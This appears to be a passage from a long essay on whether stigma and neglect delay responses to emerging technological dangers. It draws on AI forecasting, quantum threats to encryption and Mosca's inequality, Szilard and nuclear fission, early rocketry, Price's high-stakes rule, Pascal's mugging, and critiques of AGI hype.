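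Reading more research would not necessarily have improved forecasts in 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores were rising very slowly as models got bigger, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who read it would have had good reason to predict low scores. Specialists who studied AI progress directly wrote the paper, so stigma had not kept them away from the subject.

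Cotra's own work is another example. In 2020, while working for Open Philanthropy, she published a long report that used trends in computing power to estimate when AI would become transformative. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing much of the boom that followed, but judges that her central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late, which can't be confirmed until AGI arrives. By 2022 Cotra had moved her date to 2040. She had taken the subject seriously, so the simplest explanation is ordinary errors in hard calculations. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure pushed such estimates towards later dates, but admits that this is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

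After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, by Karger's account, came to understand one another's arguments but hardly changed their minds. Even the sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that systems better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking would exist by 2100, but they expected any disaster to take much longer. If unfamiliarity had been the main source of their doubt, the discussions should have reduced it. But the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most.

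The strongest evidence against the reply is that the errors continued. Prominent researchers made the subject respectable in 2023, and newspapers were covering AI progress by 2025, but Todd found that superforecasters still expected too little progress over the following eighteen months. A defender could answer that a neglected field needs more than two years to catch up, but this is less convincing because the superforecasters needed the latest results, which AI companies were publishing every few weeks.

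Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment. They could pay a random half of a group of forecasters to study AI for forty hours, then have everyone forecast results due within two years, scored with a proper scoring rule. If the half who studied did no better, a lack of knowledge would not explain the others' errors, and neither would early stigma that kept them from learning about AI.

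If forecasters did do better after forty hours of study, the researchers would still need to find out why forecasters hadn't already studied AI. They could repeat the experiment with an equally technical subject that has no history of ridicule, such as battery chemistry. If forecasters knew just as little about batteries and gained just as much from studying them, the fact that people can't read everything would be enough to explain their ignorance of AI. If they had known much less about AI than about batteries, and old grant files showed that funders had rejected proposals to measure AI progress because the subject seemed disreputable, stigma would explain much of that ignorance.

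## What late attention costs: nuclear fission, rockets and quantum code-breaking

If a technology arrives three years earlier than forecasters expected, the error does harm only if someone needed those three years to prepare. Cryptographers, who design the codes that protect private messages, have a simple way to work out when that is the case.

### Mosca's inequality

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales to speed up certain calculations, could solve some of these problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*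 (2025) describes this "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack.

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing to one inequality. He let x be the years data must stay secret, y the years it takes to change the systems that protect it, and z the years until a quantum computer can break their encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will be exposed while they still need protection.

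To see why, consider a message sent t years from now that must stay secret until year t + x. If an attacker can break the code from year z, any message sent after year z − x will be read too soon. People keep using the old code until year y, so the messages at risk are those sent between years z − x and y, a period of x + y − z years.

| Years data must stay secret (x) | Years to change systems (y) | Years until the attack (z) | Years of messages at risk |
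|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

In the last row, ten of the twenty years have already passed, and an organisation couldn't protect them even if it replaced every system today. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are usually less urgent, because a forger has to act while people still rely on the old signatures. For signatures, x is close to zero, so the trouble starts only if y is greater than z.

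Nobody knows z, so Mosca gave probabilities. In 2015 he put the chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used code, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. An organisation whose x and y added up to sixteen years therefore had an even chance of losing some secrets. The year 2026 is nearly over with no public sign of a machine that can break RSA-2048, as Mosca's figures suggested was more likely.

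The years in y are hard to reduce. A company can remove malicious software or dismiss a corrupt employee as soon as it finds them, but Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that replacing a broken code generally takes years unless a substitute is ready. According to the security company QuSecure, one reason is that many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so each needs a separate update.

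Outside cryptography x is usually zero, because a new weapon does no damage before it exists. We then only need to compare lead time with warning time, the period between people taking a danger seriously and its arrival. Silence does no harm while the danger is further away than the lead time, but each year of silence after that leaves society unprotected for a year.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI would ever have a fire alarm, a clear sign that it is time to act. Quantum code-breaking may have one, but it would come too late to start preparing. The largest number that anyone has factored on a quantum computer without cheating is 15, according to Cloudflare, so the machines still look harmless. But even conservative estimates put the breaking of today's codes less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring. An American government order of June 2026 gives agencies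 four and a half years to protect just the key exchanges of their most important systems.

Warning time also looks longer afterwards than it did to the people involved. *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the American historian of intelligence Roberta Wohlstetter, examines Japan's attack of December 1941. American codebreakers had intercepted a diplomatic message from September in which Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. Its meaning was obvious after the attack, but beforehand analysts would have had to pick it out from similar enquiries about other ports, signs that Japan would strike Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union, and earlier false alarms. Wohlstetter called the useful messages signals and the rest noise, and concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but far too much noise.

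In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling described a tendency among planners "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This is an honest mistake, but stigma could still contribute to it, because a subject stays unfamiliar if respectable people avoid it.

### Rutherford and the atom

By the 1930s, physicists had heard three decades of speculation about atomic energy. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. Francis Aston said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects these predictions and many others. An official who started preparing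 for atomic bombs in 1903 would have been about forty years early.

The same predictions show that scientists could discuss atomic energy openly. Pierre Curie warned in his Nobel lecture about what criminals might do with radium. Two presidents of the British Association, Britain's main public forum for science, discussed the explosive energy of radium in their official addresses.

Ernest Rutherford disliked this kind of talk, and at the association's meeting in September 1933 he called it "moonshine". But he limited the remark to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers covered it less carefully. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), published in Rutherford's native New Zealand, reported that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine and omitted his qualification.

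His reasons were technical. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all used far more. This was a sound objection to that method, but it didn't rule out a self-sustaining reaction. He had no evidence that one existed.

Rutherford also expressed his doubt in private. Badash and colleagues quote a letter in which he told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if atoms could disintegrate in that way, they would have done so long ago. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. But the historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford was less certain than he sounded, partly because a senior defence official, Maurice Hankey, remembered him quietly advising the government to keep an eye on the subject. The two accounts are compatible if Rutherford thought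 atomic weapons unlikely but worth watching. His public remark would then have left out a small worry that he shared with the government.

### Szilard's early idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech in *The Times*. On 12 September 1933, at a street corner in London, he thought of a way round the objection. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two would release four, and the four would release eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

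The remark in ANS's *Anniversary* that the chain reaction "worked the first time it was tried", in December 1942, leaves out five years of failure. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain it, and parts of the patent were wrong, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). His last hope was indium. When experiments ruled it out, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Even the idea's inventor had come to doubt it, just as chemists in Berlin were discovering that uranium nuclei split in two when they absorb a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram.

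A government that had believed Szilard in 1934 could have paid for a search through the elements, but it couldn't have built a defence against a bomb that nobody knew how to make. The search might have succeeded early. That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces in Enrico Fermi's experiments in Rome. Hardly anyone pursued the idea. She had offered no experimental evidence, but a disputed claim to have found a new element had also hurt her reputation, so stigma may have played a part. If it did, the world may have been lucky, because an earlier discovery would have given Germany several more years to work on a bomb before the war.

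### What counts as conservative

Szilard and Fermi were both in New York by 1939. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls sending word to Fermi through the physicist Isidor Rabi that splitting uranium probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should keep it secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

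Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have disagreed this way even if they had given the same odds. Fermi's rule is good for deciding what to assert in a scientific paper, but Szilard's is better for deciding what to prepare for. At odds of one in ten, a precaution is worth taking if the loss it would prevent is more than ten times the sacrifice it requires.

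The first precaution was cheap. Szilard needed a gram of radium to test whether uranium released neutrons. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, but a less wealthy friend lent him $2,000. On 3 March 1939, after an afternoon's work at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons. Fermi, who had doubted the idea but set out to test it, soon confirmed the result with his own experiment.

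### Two years of delay

Szilard assumed that money would now be easy to find. But after Fermi visited the Navy, one of its advisers telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to support such research. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August, but the banker's adviser who had offered to deliver it did not do so until October. A director of the Union Carbon and Carbide Company declined to lend $2,000 worth of graphite because it would mean gambling with the stockholders' money.

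Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met on 21 October 1939. The Army's representative argued at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner asked whether the Army's budget could be cut in that case, and the officer gave way. The promised $6,000 arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, from the end of June 1939 until the money arrived, nobody in the United States carried out an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

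In June 1940 Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, gathered a group of physicists to advise it and told them their first meeting would be their last. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad if the advice had come from foreigners and recent immigrants. Szilard says the work then stopped for another six months. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 that November.

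In this case, an official held back for fear of looking foolish, but he was protecting his budget and did not secretly believe in the bomb. Szilard suspected a similar fear at Columbia, which gave him laboratory space for only three months, "perhaps" because the idea was too fantastic to be respectable. He later said that most scientists have only one real fear, making fools of themselves, and that Einstein did not have this fear.

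Szilard's account is one-sided because he was the advocate everyone had kept waiting. The doubters sometimes had good reasons. In spring 1939 Szilard and Fermi both believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them they were wrong. Szilard's next plan, to use graphite, was right, but nobody could be sure until Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

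The possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to Badash and colleagues, and newspapers and radio discussed it, so silence among scientists can't explain the delay either. Most nuclear physicists thought the next generation would build the bomb.

A better estimate changed officials' minds. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, rather than many tons of the metal. A British committee agreed in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs locked the committee's reports in his safe, and in August a visiting physicist, Mark Oliphant, found that Briggs had shown them to nobody. Roosevelt approved a full effort that October.

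The two American halts lasted a little over a year in total. If each lost month delayed the first bomb test by a month, then without the halts the test would have taken place around May 1944, before the Allied landings in Normandy, instead of in July 1945. The halts can't have delayed it by more than that, because the real bottleneck was building enormous factories to make the explosive material. The loss that Szilard feared never happened, because Germany didn't manage to build even a working reactor. The Americans turned out not to need the time they had wasted, but nobody could have counted on that in 1939.

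### Silence for the sake of secrecy

Szilard himself was campaigning for secrecy throughout this period. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America stop publishing on the subject. The Columbia teams sent their neutron results to a journal and asked it to wait. Then Joliot's team published in *Nature*, and Fermi saw no point in holding back. Szilard still wanted to withhold the Columbia results, because he thought Joliot would come round once he realised that the Americans could see his results and he couldn't see theirs. The head of the department decided against him, partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois whom Szilard had already told about the results under a promise of secrecy.

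He succeeded a year later. Fermi had measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but the department took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same quantity, probably with impure graphite, and got a value more than twice as high. With no American figure to compare, he concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, but the episode shows why Fermi valued publication, which lets physicists catch one another's mistakes.

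The motive for this silence was secrecy, not embarrassment. Szilard wanted people to act on the danger without the enemy learning about it. It is hard for an outsider to tell the two motives apart, but Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, did so in 1942. He noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed that it had become a military secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

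### Rockets

Rockets had a worse reputation among American scientists than atomic energy ever did. In January 1920 the *New York Times* ridiculed the physicist Robert Goddard for proposing to send one to the Moon, saying that he seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". The writer wrongly believed that a rocket needs air to push against. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

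In the late 1930s a group led by Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) wanted to use rockets to help heavy aircraft take off. By von Kármán's account, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose to work on icy windscreens instead and left Caltech "the Buck Rogers job", a reference to a comic-strip spaceman. Frank Malina, another member of the group, recalled that the word "rocket" had such a bad reputation among serious scientists that the group thought it wise to drop it. They wrote "jet propulsion" instead, and in 1944 their organisation became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

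This is better evidence of stigma than anything in the history of fission, because the rocket researchers believed in the technology and changed their language to avoid scorn. But the stigma hardly delayed their work. The National Academy of Sciences funded them in 1939, and their rockets helped a small aircraft take off in August 1941.

Germany still got much further. Its army had funded rocket research since the early 1930s, partly because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its heavy guns but didn't mention rockets. After 1945 the United States brought over German engineers and parts for about a hundred V-2s, the rockets Germany had fired at London and Antwerp. Stigma may explain some of the American lag, but much of the German lead came from having an army with a reason to want rockets and the money to build them.

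The British had trouble believing the V-2 existed. The chief doubter was Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who as Frederick Lindemann had once employed Szilard at Oxford. At a meeting of ministers and advisers on 29 June 1943, he suggested that the reports of a giant rocket might be a hoax to distract from another weapon.

Cherwell's argument was mostly about engineering. British rockets burned cordite, a solid fuel that needs a heavy steel case, and specialists who scaled up that design got a rocket weighing sixty tons or more. He was right to find such a rocket implausible, but the V-2 used a different design. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about thirteen tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

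Cherwell probably wasn't acting out of fear for his reputation, since he was speaking in secret to people who already trusted him, and he argued against a danger that others in the room took seriously. Stigma could still have kept officials from reading about liquid fuel earlier. Goddard had flown a liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, and amateur societies (Arthur C. Clarke belonged to the British one) had discussed such rockets for years. But by 1943 an engineer named Isaac Lubbock was testing a liquid-fuel motor for the British government, and the official estimates still assumed cordite. Poor communication between departments would explain the mistake just as well.

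Cherwell's doubts did very little harm. R. V. Jones, a former student of Cherwell's who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff, argued at the same meeting that the rocket was real. Churchill accepted this, and bombers attacked the research station at Peenemünde seven weeks later. The first V-2 reached London in September 1944. It flew faster than sound and nobody could shoot it down, so there was no slow-to-build defence that Cherwell's doubts could have delayed. Believing in the rocket earlier would have brought forward some bombing raids and perhaps some plans for shelters and evacuation.

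### Shor's proof and the search for new codes

Scientists discussed the quantum threat openly from the beginning. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. Ordinary computers have no known quick way to find the pattern for the numbers of more than 600 digits used in RSA-2048, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly.

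Cryptographers began developing alternatives within a few years, and held their first workshop on "post-quantum" codes in 2006. A decade later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers worldwide to submit designs and to attack one another's. In 2022 researchers broke two prominent candidates using ordinary computers. NIST published three standards based on the surviving designs in August 2024, after what it calls an eight-year effort (NIST 2024).

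Officials started on the slow parts of the job before the standards were ready. A presidential memorandum of May 2022 required federal departments to list the systems that used vulnerable codes, according to Coker (2024), in *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at White House Event on Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Doing this work while the standards were still being written shortened y.

Two of the three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them resembles finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions. In April 2024, a few months before NIST issued the standards, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice-based cryptography in general. Other researchers soon found a mistake in the ninth step that invalidated the result.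 Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, praised peer review and said NIST should proceed as planned.

This resembles the start of the cold fusion affair, with a startling claim and a quick refutation. But Chen had published every step, so critics could point to the exact line that failed, whereas researchers who couldn't reproduce cold fusion had to wonder whether they had used the wrong electrode. Research on quantum attacks remained as respectable as before.

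### The lattice results of November 2026

AI systems have recently contributed to these attacks. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on the findings of an unreleased Claude model. The papers include proofs that a computer can check. The most important paper contains a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. Structured lattices have regular patterns that make a code faster and its keys smaller. The algorithm's running time grows quasi-polynomially with the size of the lattice, which is much slower than exponential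 growth.

An attack like this can be faster in theory but useless in practice. In an invented example, the old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power 2(log₂ n)³. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. The new attack takes fewer steps only when n is above about 9,000.

An independent panel of 21 academic and industry researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the papers and called the scale of the computation an attack would need "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the weakest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). The dangerous growth also applies only when designers enlarge each building block of the lattice. Both standards keep the blocks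 at a size of 256 and use more of them to reach higher security levels.

The panel nevertheless expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum codes, because far smaller quantum computers could break the old ones. It also advised organisations to combine codes based on different mathematics and to design systems so that engineers can replace a single code quickly. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said it had become less confident in structured lattices for the long term, but three of the papers had made it more confident in unstructured ones.

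On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and said it would retire the old codes sooner than planned, though it gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It was responding to the lattice papers and to rapid advances in AI and quantum computing more generally. Britain kept its timetable, with the most important systems due to switch by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

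In Mosca's terms, the lattice results raise the possibility of a second migration, away from the new codes, with its own x, y and z. Nobody can say what z is, but engineers can make y much smaller before anyone knows what the threat will be, by building systems that can swap one code for another in months. NIST had already prepared to some extent for a failure of lattice codes, since its third standard, for signatures, doesn't use lattices.

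### Why the quantum threat was respectable

Shor proved that a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break the codes in use. A cryptographer could accept this, work on replacements for twenty years and still doubt that anyone would ever build the machine. The mathematician Gil Kalai, for example, has long argued that errors will prevent useful quantum computers, which is consistent with Shor's proof. A physicist who took an interest in cold fusion had no similar proof to justify it, because the dispute was over whether the effect existed at all. The forecasters in Price's account, who wanted their organisation to list cold fusion as a possibility, had no theorem to show it either.

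Cryptographers are also unusual in planning for their own methods to fail. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that "cryptography is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence." People make their names in the field by breaking codes that others trusted, so warning that today's protection will fail is ordinary work. In most sciences, someone who says that the foundations are about to give way has to work hard to justify the claim.

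It also helped that governments were an obvious customer for protection against the threat, since they keep some secrets for decades and have agencies to guard them. Once NIST had asked for designs, a young researcher could work on a distant danger and expect publications, colleagues and perhaps a standard to show for it. The danger was also easier to take seriously because stolen records and forged signatures don't sound like science fiction.

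Even with all these advantages, preparation was slow. NIST opened its process 22 years after Shor's result, and the last federal systems are due to switch 41 years after it. Most of the traffic between people's browsers and Cloudflare's network gained post-quantum protection only in October 2025. The share reached 73 per cent by December 2026, but only 18 per cent of the servers behind that network supported the new codes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. If the attack arrives in 2031, the year Mosca gave even odds, anyone who recorded messages in the old codes from 2021 onwards will be able to read those that were meant to stay secret for ten years.

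## When silence or dismissal is the better choice

Early attention can also do harm. A government that investigates one warning has less money for the next, and people may ignore an expert's correct warning because an earlier one was wrong. It is sometimes sensible to dismiss a far-fetched warning. Even when a danger is real, a person who knows of it should sometimes keep the details to herself.

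### The high-stakes rule

The usual case for listening to unlikely warnings is that the worse a possible error would be, the less evidence we should need before looking into it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) develops the underlying idea with the example of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Researchers give a dioxin to some laboratory animals and compare their cancer rate with that of animals that got none. They must decide how big a difference justifies blaming the chemical. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives, where the difference was only chance, but more false negatives, where they miss a real effect. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

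Douglas argues that researchers should weigh the consequences of error when they choose a standard of evidence, because a false positive may lead to needless regulation and a false negative to needless cancers. Other philosophers had wanted scientists to leave the consequences to whoever uses the results. She replies that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so their mistakes can do harm whether or not scientists consider the consequences. Scientists also risk error when they choose methods and classify data, and officials never hear about those choices.

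Douglas was writing about how much evidence scientists need to accept a claim. Huw Price applies the same thinking to an earlier decision, whether to look at the claim at all, and suggests the slogan "High stakes/low bar". We can write his rule as an inequality:

p × L > C

We should investigate a claim if pL > C, where p is the probability that the claim is true, L is the loss we could avoid by investigating it (including missed opportunities), and C is the time and money the investigation would take.

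Price thinks it should be uncontroversial that a 5 per cent chance of cold fusion deserves serious attention. Google spent about $10 million looking for it. At 5 per cent, a search certain to find any real effect was worth that money if the avoidable loss was more than $200 million ($10 million divided by 0.05). If the search had only a one in ten chance of finding a real effect, the loss would have to be more than $2 billion.

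| Probability that the effect is real | Smallest loss that justifies the search, if it would certainly find the effect | The same, if it has a one in ten chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The world spends trillions of dollars a year on energy, so even a physicist who gave cold fusion one chance in 10,000 could have approved of Google's search. The 5 per cent bar is often much higher than the rule would require. Price chose it because he thought nobody would ignore a one in twenty chance of interesting new physics, even with no energy at stake.

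He also points out that one of the eighteen reviewers in the Department of Energy's 2004 review, or more than 5 per cent, found the evidence completely convincing. But the share of reviewers who are convinced is a poor estimate of a claim's probability, because a single believer on a panel of twenty could then be enough for any claim to meet the threshold.

The rule can also favour dismissal. Price quotes a later paper in which Douglas compares emergency rooms with courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal, but courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price says a false positive in energy research does very little harm, which is fair if it wastes only some time and money. A false warning of catastrophe could do far more harm if it led a government to ban a useful technology.

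Some philosophers reject Douglas's starting point. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists should set standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone. Scientists who let social values decide how much evidence is enough would find it harder to agree, because people disagree about those values, and they might slip into wishful thinking. This is a stronger objection to Douglas than to Price, because a scientist can investigate a claim without accepting it.

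### More claims than anyone can check

The inequality treats each claim as if it were the only one. Suppose a funder has $100 million, each investigation costs $10 million, and 200 claims satisfy the inequality. The funder can investigate only ten, so investigating one means ignoring another that also satisfies it.

Ranking claims by p × L and starting at the top would tend to favor those whose supporters exaggerate most, because both numbers are guesses, often by people who already believe the claim. Price himself was overconfident about cold fusion and lost his bets on it. Most fringe ideas fail, so a funder who trusted these estimates would mostly pay for failures. Price asks whether science could get rid of harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and admits that he isn't sure.

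Ranking by p × L also favours claims with enormous stakes, however unlikely they are. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* summarises Nick Bostrom's version, in which a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward in return. Even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that the mugger will pay, the mugger can promise a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. The expected reward is then a thousand times the wallet's value, so someone who strictly follows the rule would hand over the wallet.

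Becoming more doubtful as the promise grows may not work for Pascal, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. Mathematicians can write gigantic numbers very briefly. In one notation, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The extra arrow hardly complicates the mugger's story, so someone who judges stories by their simplicity will find it only slightly less likely, even though the promised reward is unimaginably larger.

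Balfour describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to make the same demand. Anyone who can say that a project might prevent extinction can make a similar argument. If the future could contain trillions of people, a one in a billion chance of saving it is worth thousands of lives in expectation, and someone could claim odds like that for almost any project.

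Rejecting such demands has its own difficulties. Most people would choose a treatment with a 99 per cent chance of saving a million people over one certain to save a thousand. We could then repeat the trade, each time multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number saved by a thousand. After a thousand such trades, each of which looked like an improvement, the chance of saving anyone would be about 1 in 23,000.

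In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous payoffs has an unpleasant consequence. A "reckless" theory requires giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. A "timid" one sometimes requires refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories allow option A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

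In practice, a funder could be timid and ignore any risk less likely than, say, one in a million. That rule would exclude Pascal's mugger but not AI, since the typical researcher in Katja Grace's surveys gave extinction or something comparably bad a 5 or 10 per cent chance. Those figures were rough impressions, but they would have to be thousands of times too high for the risk to resemble a mugging.

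### Cautious predictions and cautious decisions

Scientists often dismiss a dramatic possibility because they want to be cautious, but that word can mislead, because people who fear different mistakes make opposite assumptions in the name of caution. Yudkowsky gave the example of a planned toll bridge in 2001. A cautious revenue forecast assumes that half as many drivers will use the bridge as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, mostly in heavy lorries.

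Early in the covid pandemic, many people, including epidemiologists, said there was no good evidence that masks worked, and didn't suggest wearing them anyway. This was a cautious summary of the research but risky advice, because masks were a small burden and might have helped. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed in the same way in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative.

So an expert can think a danger unlikely and still recommend preparing for it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats "probably not" as the end of the discussion. It also means the expert doesn't have to sound more convinced than she is to justify a precaution.

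Some experts would say they have no probability to put into the rule. They distrust long chains of abstract argument, and might write 5 per cent on a survey without really believing it. Price finds a similar attitude in a *New Scientist* editorial, which said there was no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work. He replies that a ship's captain who is told there is no compelling reason to expect icebergs should ask whether there is good reason to be confident there are none.

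He is right about icebergs, because captains know that ships meet them. But if we had to act on every claim we couldn't rule out, we would also have to pay the mugger. A warning needs some positive evidence, such as a working prototype, a steady trend or a calculation that others can check. Szilard had little such evidence for a chain reaction in 1934 and a good deal by March 1939, so an official could reasonably have ignored him the first time and listened the second.

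### Talk that sells

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues that much talk of AGI is a sales pitch rather than a sincere prediction. In its view, companies keep saying that AGI is close because investors who believe them will pay for the enormous computing infrastructure the companies need. Governments that believe them may help the companies race ahead, and the belief gives those governments an excuse to do little about the AI already in use. As an example of this commercial thinking, the institute cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

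The institute thinks warnings of existential risk often have the same effect. They make flawed systems look all-powerful, and they encourage the idea that America must reach AGI before China does. The institute also recalls that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, hoping for broad advances in AI, but the programme failed to meet its goals.

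Price and Nate Soares describe experts who say less in public than they believe, but company leaders may say more than they believe. If they do, a government that assumed experts were too embarrassed to speak, and so treated every public forecast as an understatement, would inflate claims that were already exaggerated.

Exaggeration would also make it harder for sincere people to speak. In the earlier example, where one speaker in five was an enthusiast, a third of the people who said "soon" were enthusiasts. If half of all speakers were enthusiasts or salespeople, that share would rise to two-thirds. A careful scientist might then keep quiet to avoid sounding like an advertisement.

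The best reply is that a claim can be profitable and still be sincere, or true. Shane Legg acted on his forecast years before he had a company to promote. Grace's respondents gave their 5 per cent estimate anonymously and had no reason to think it would attract investors. In Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, company leaders' forecasts were also more accurate than those of superforecasters or the public. And the employees who spoke anonymously to Axios in 2026 sounded more alarmed than their companies did in public, which would be strange if the alarm were only marketing.

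Alarming talk can also be bad for business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies, before going public, had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models weren't unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and let only trusted testers use its most powerful capabilities in that area. This meant fewer customers for those capabilities, at least at first, though the announcement also advertised the model's power.

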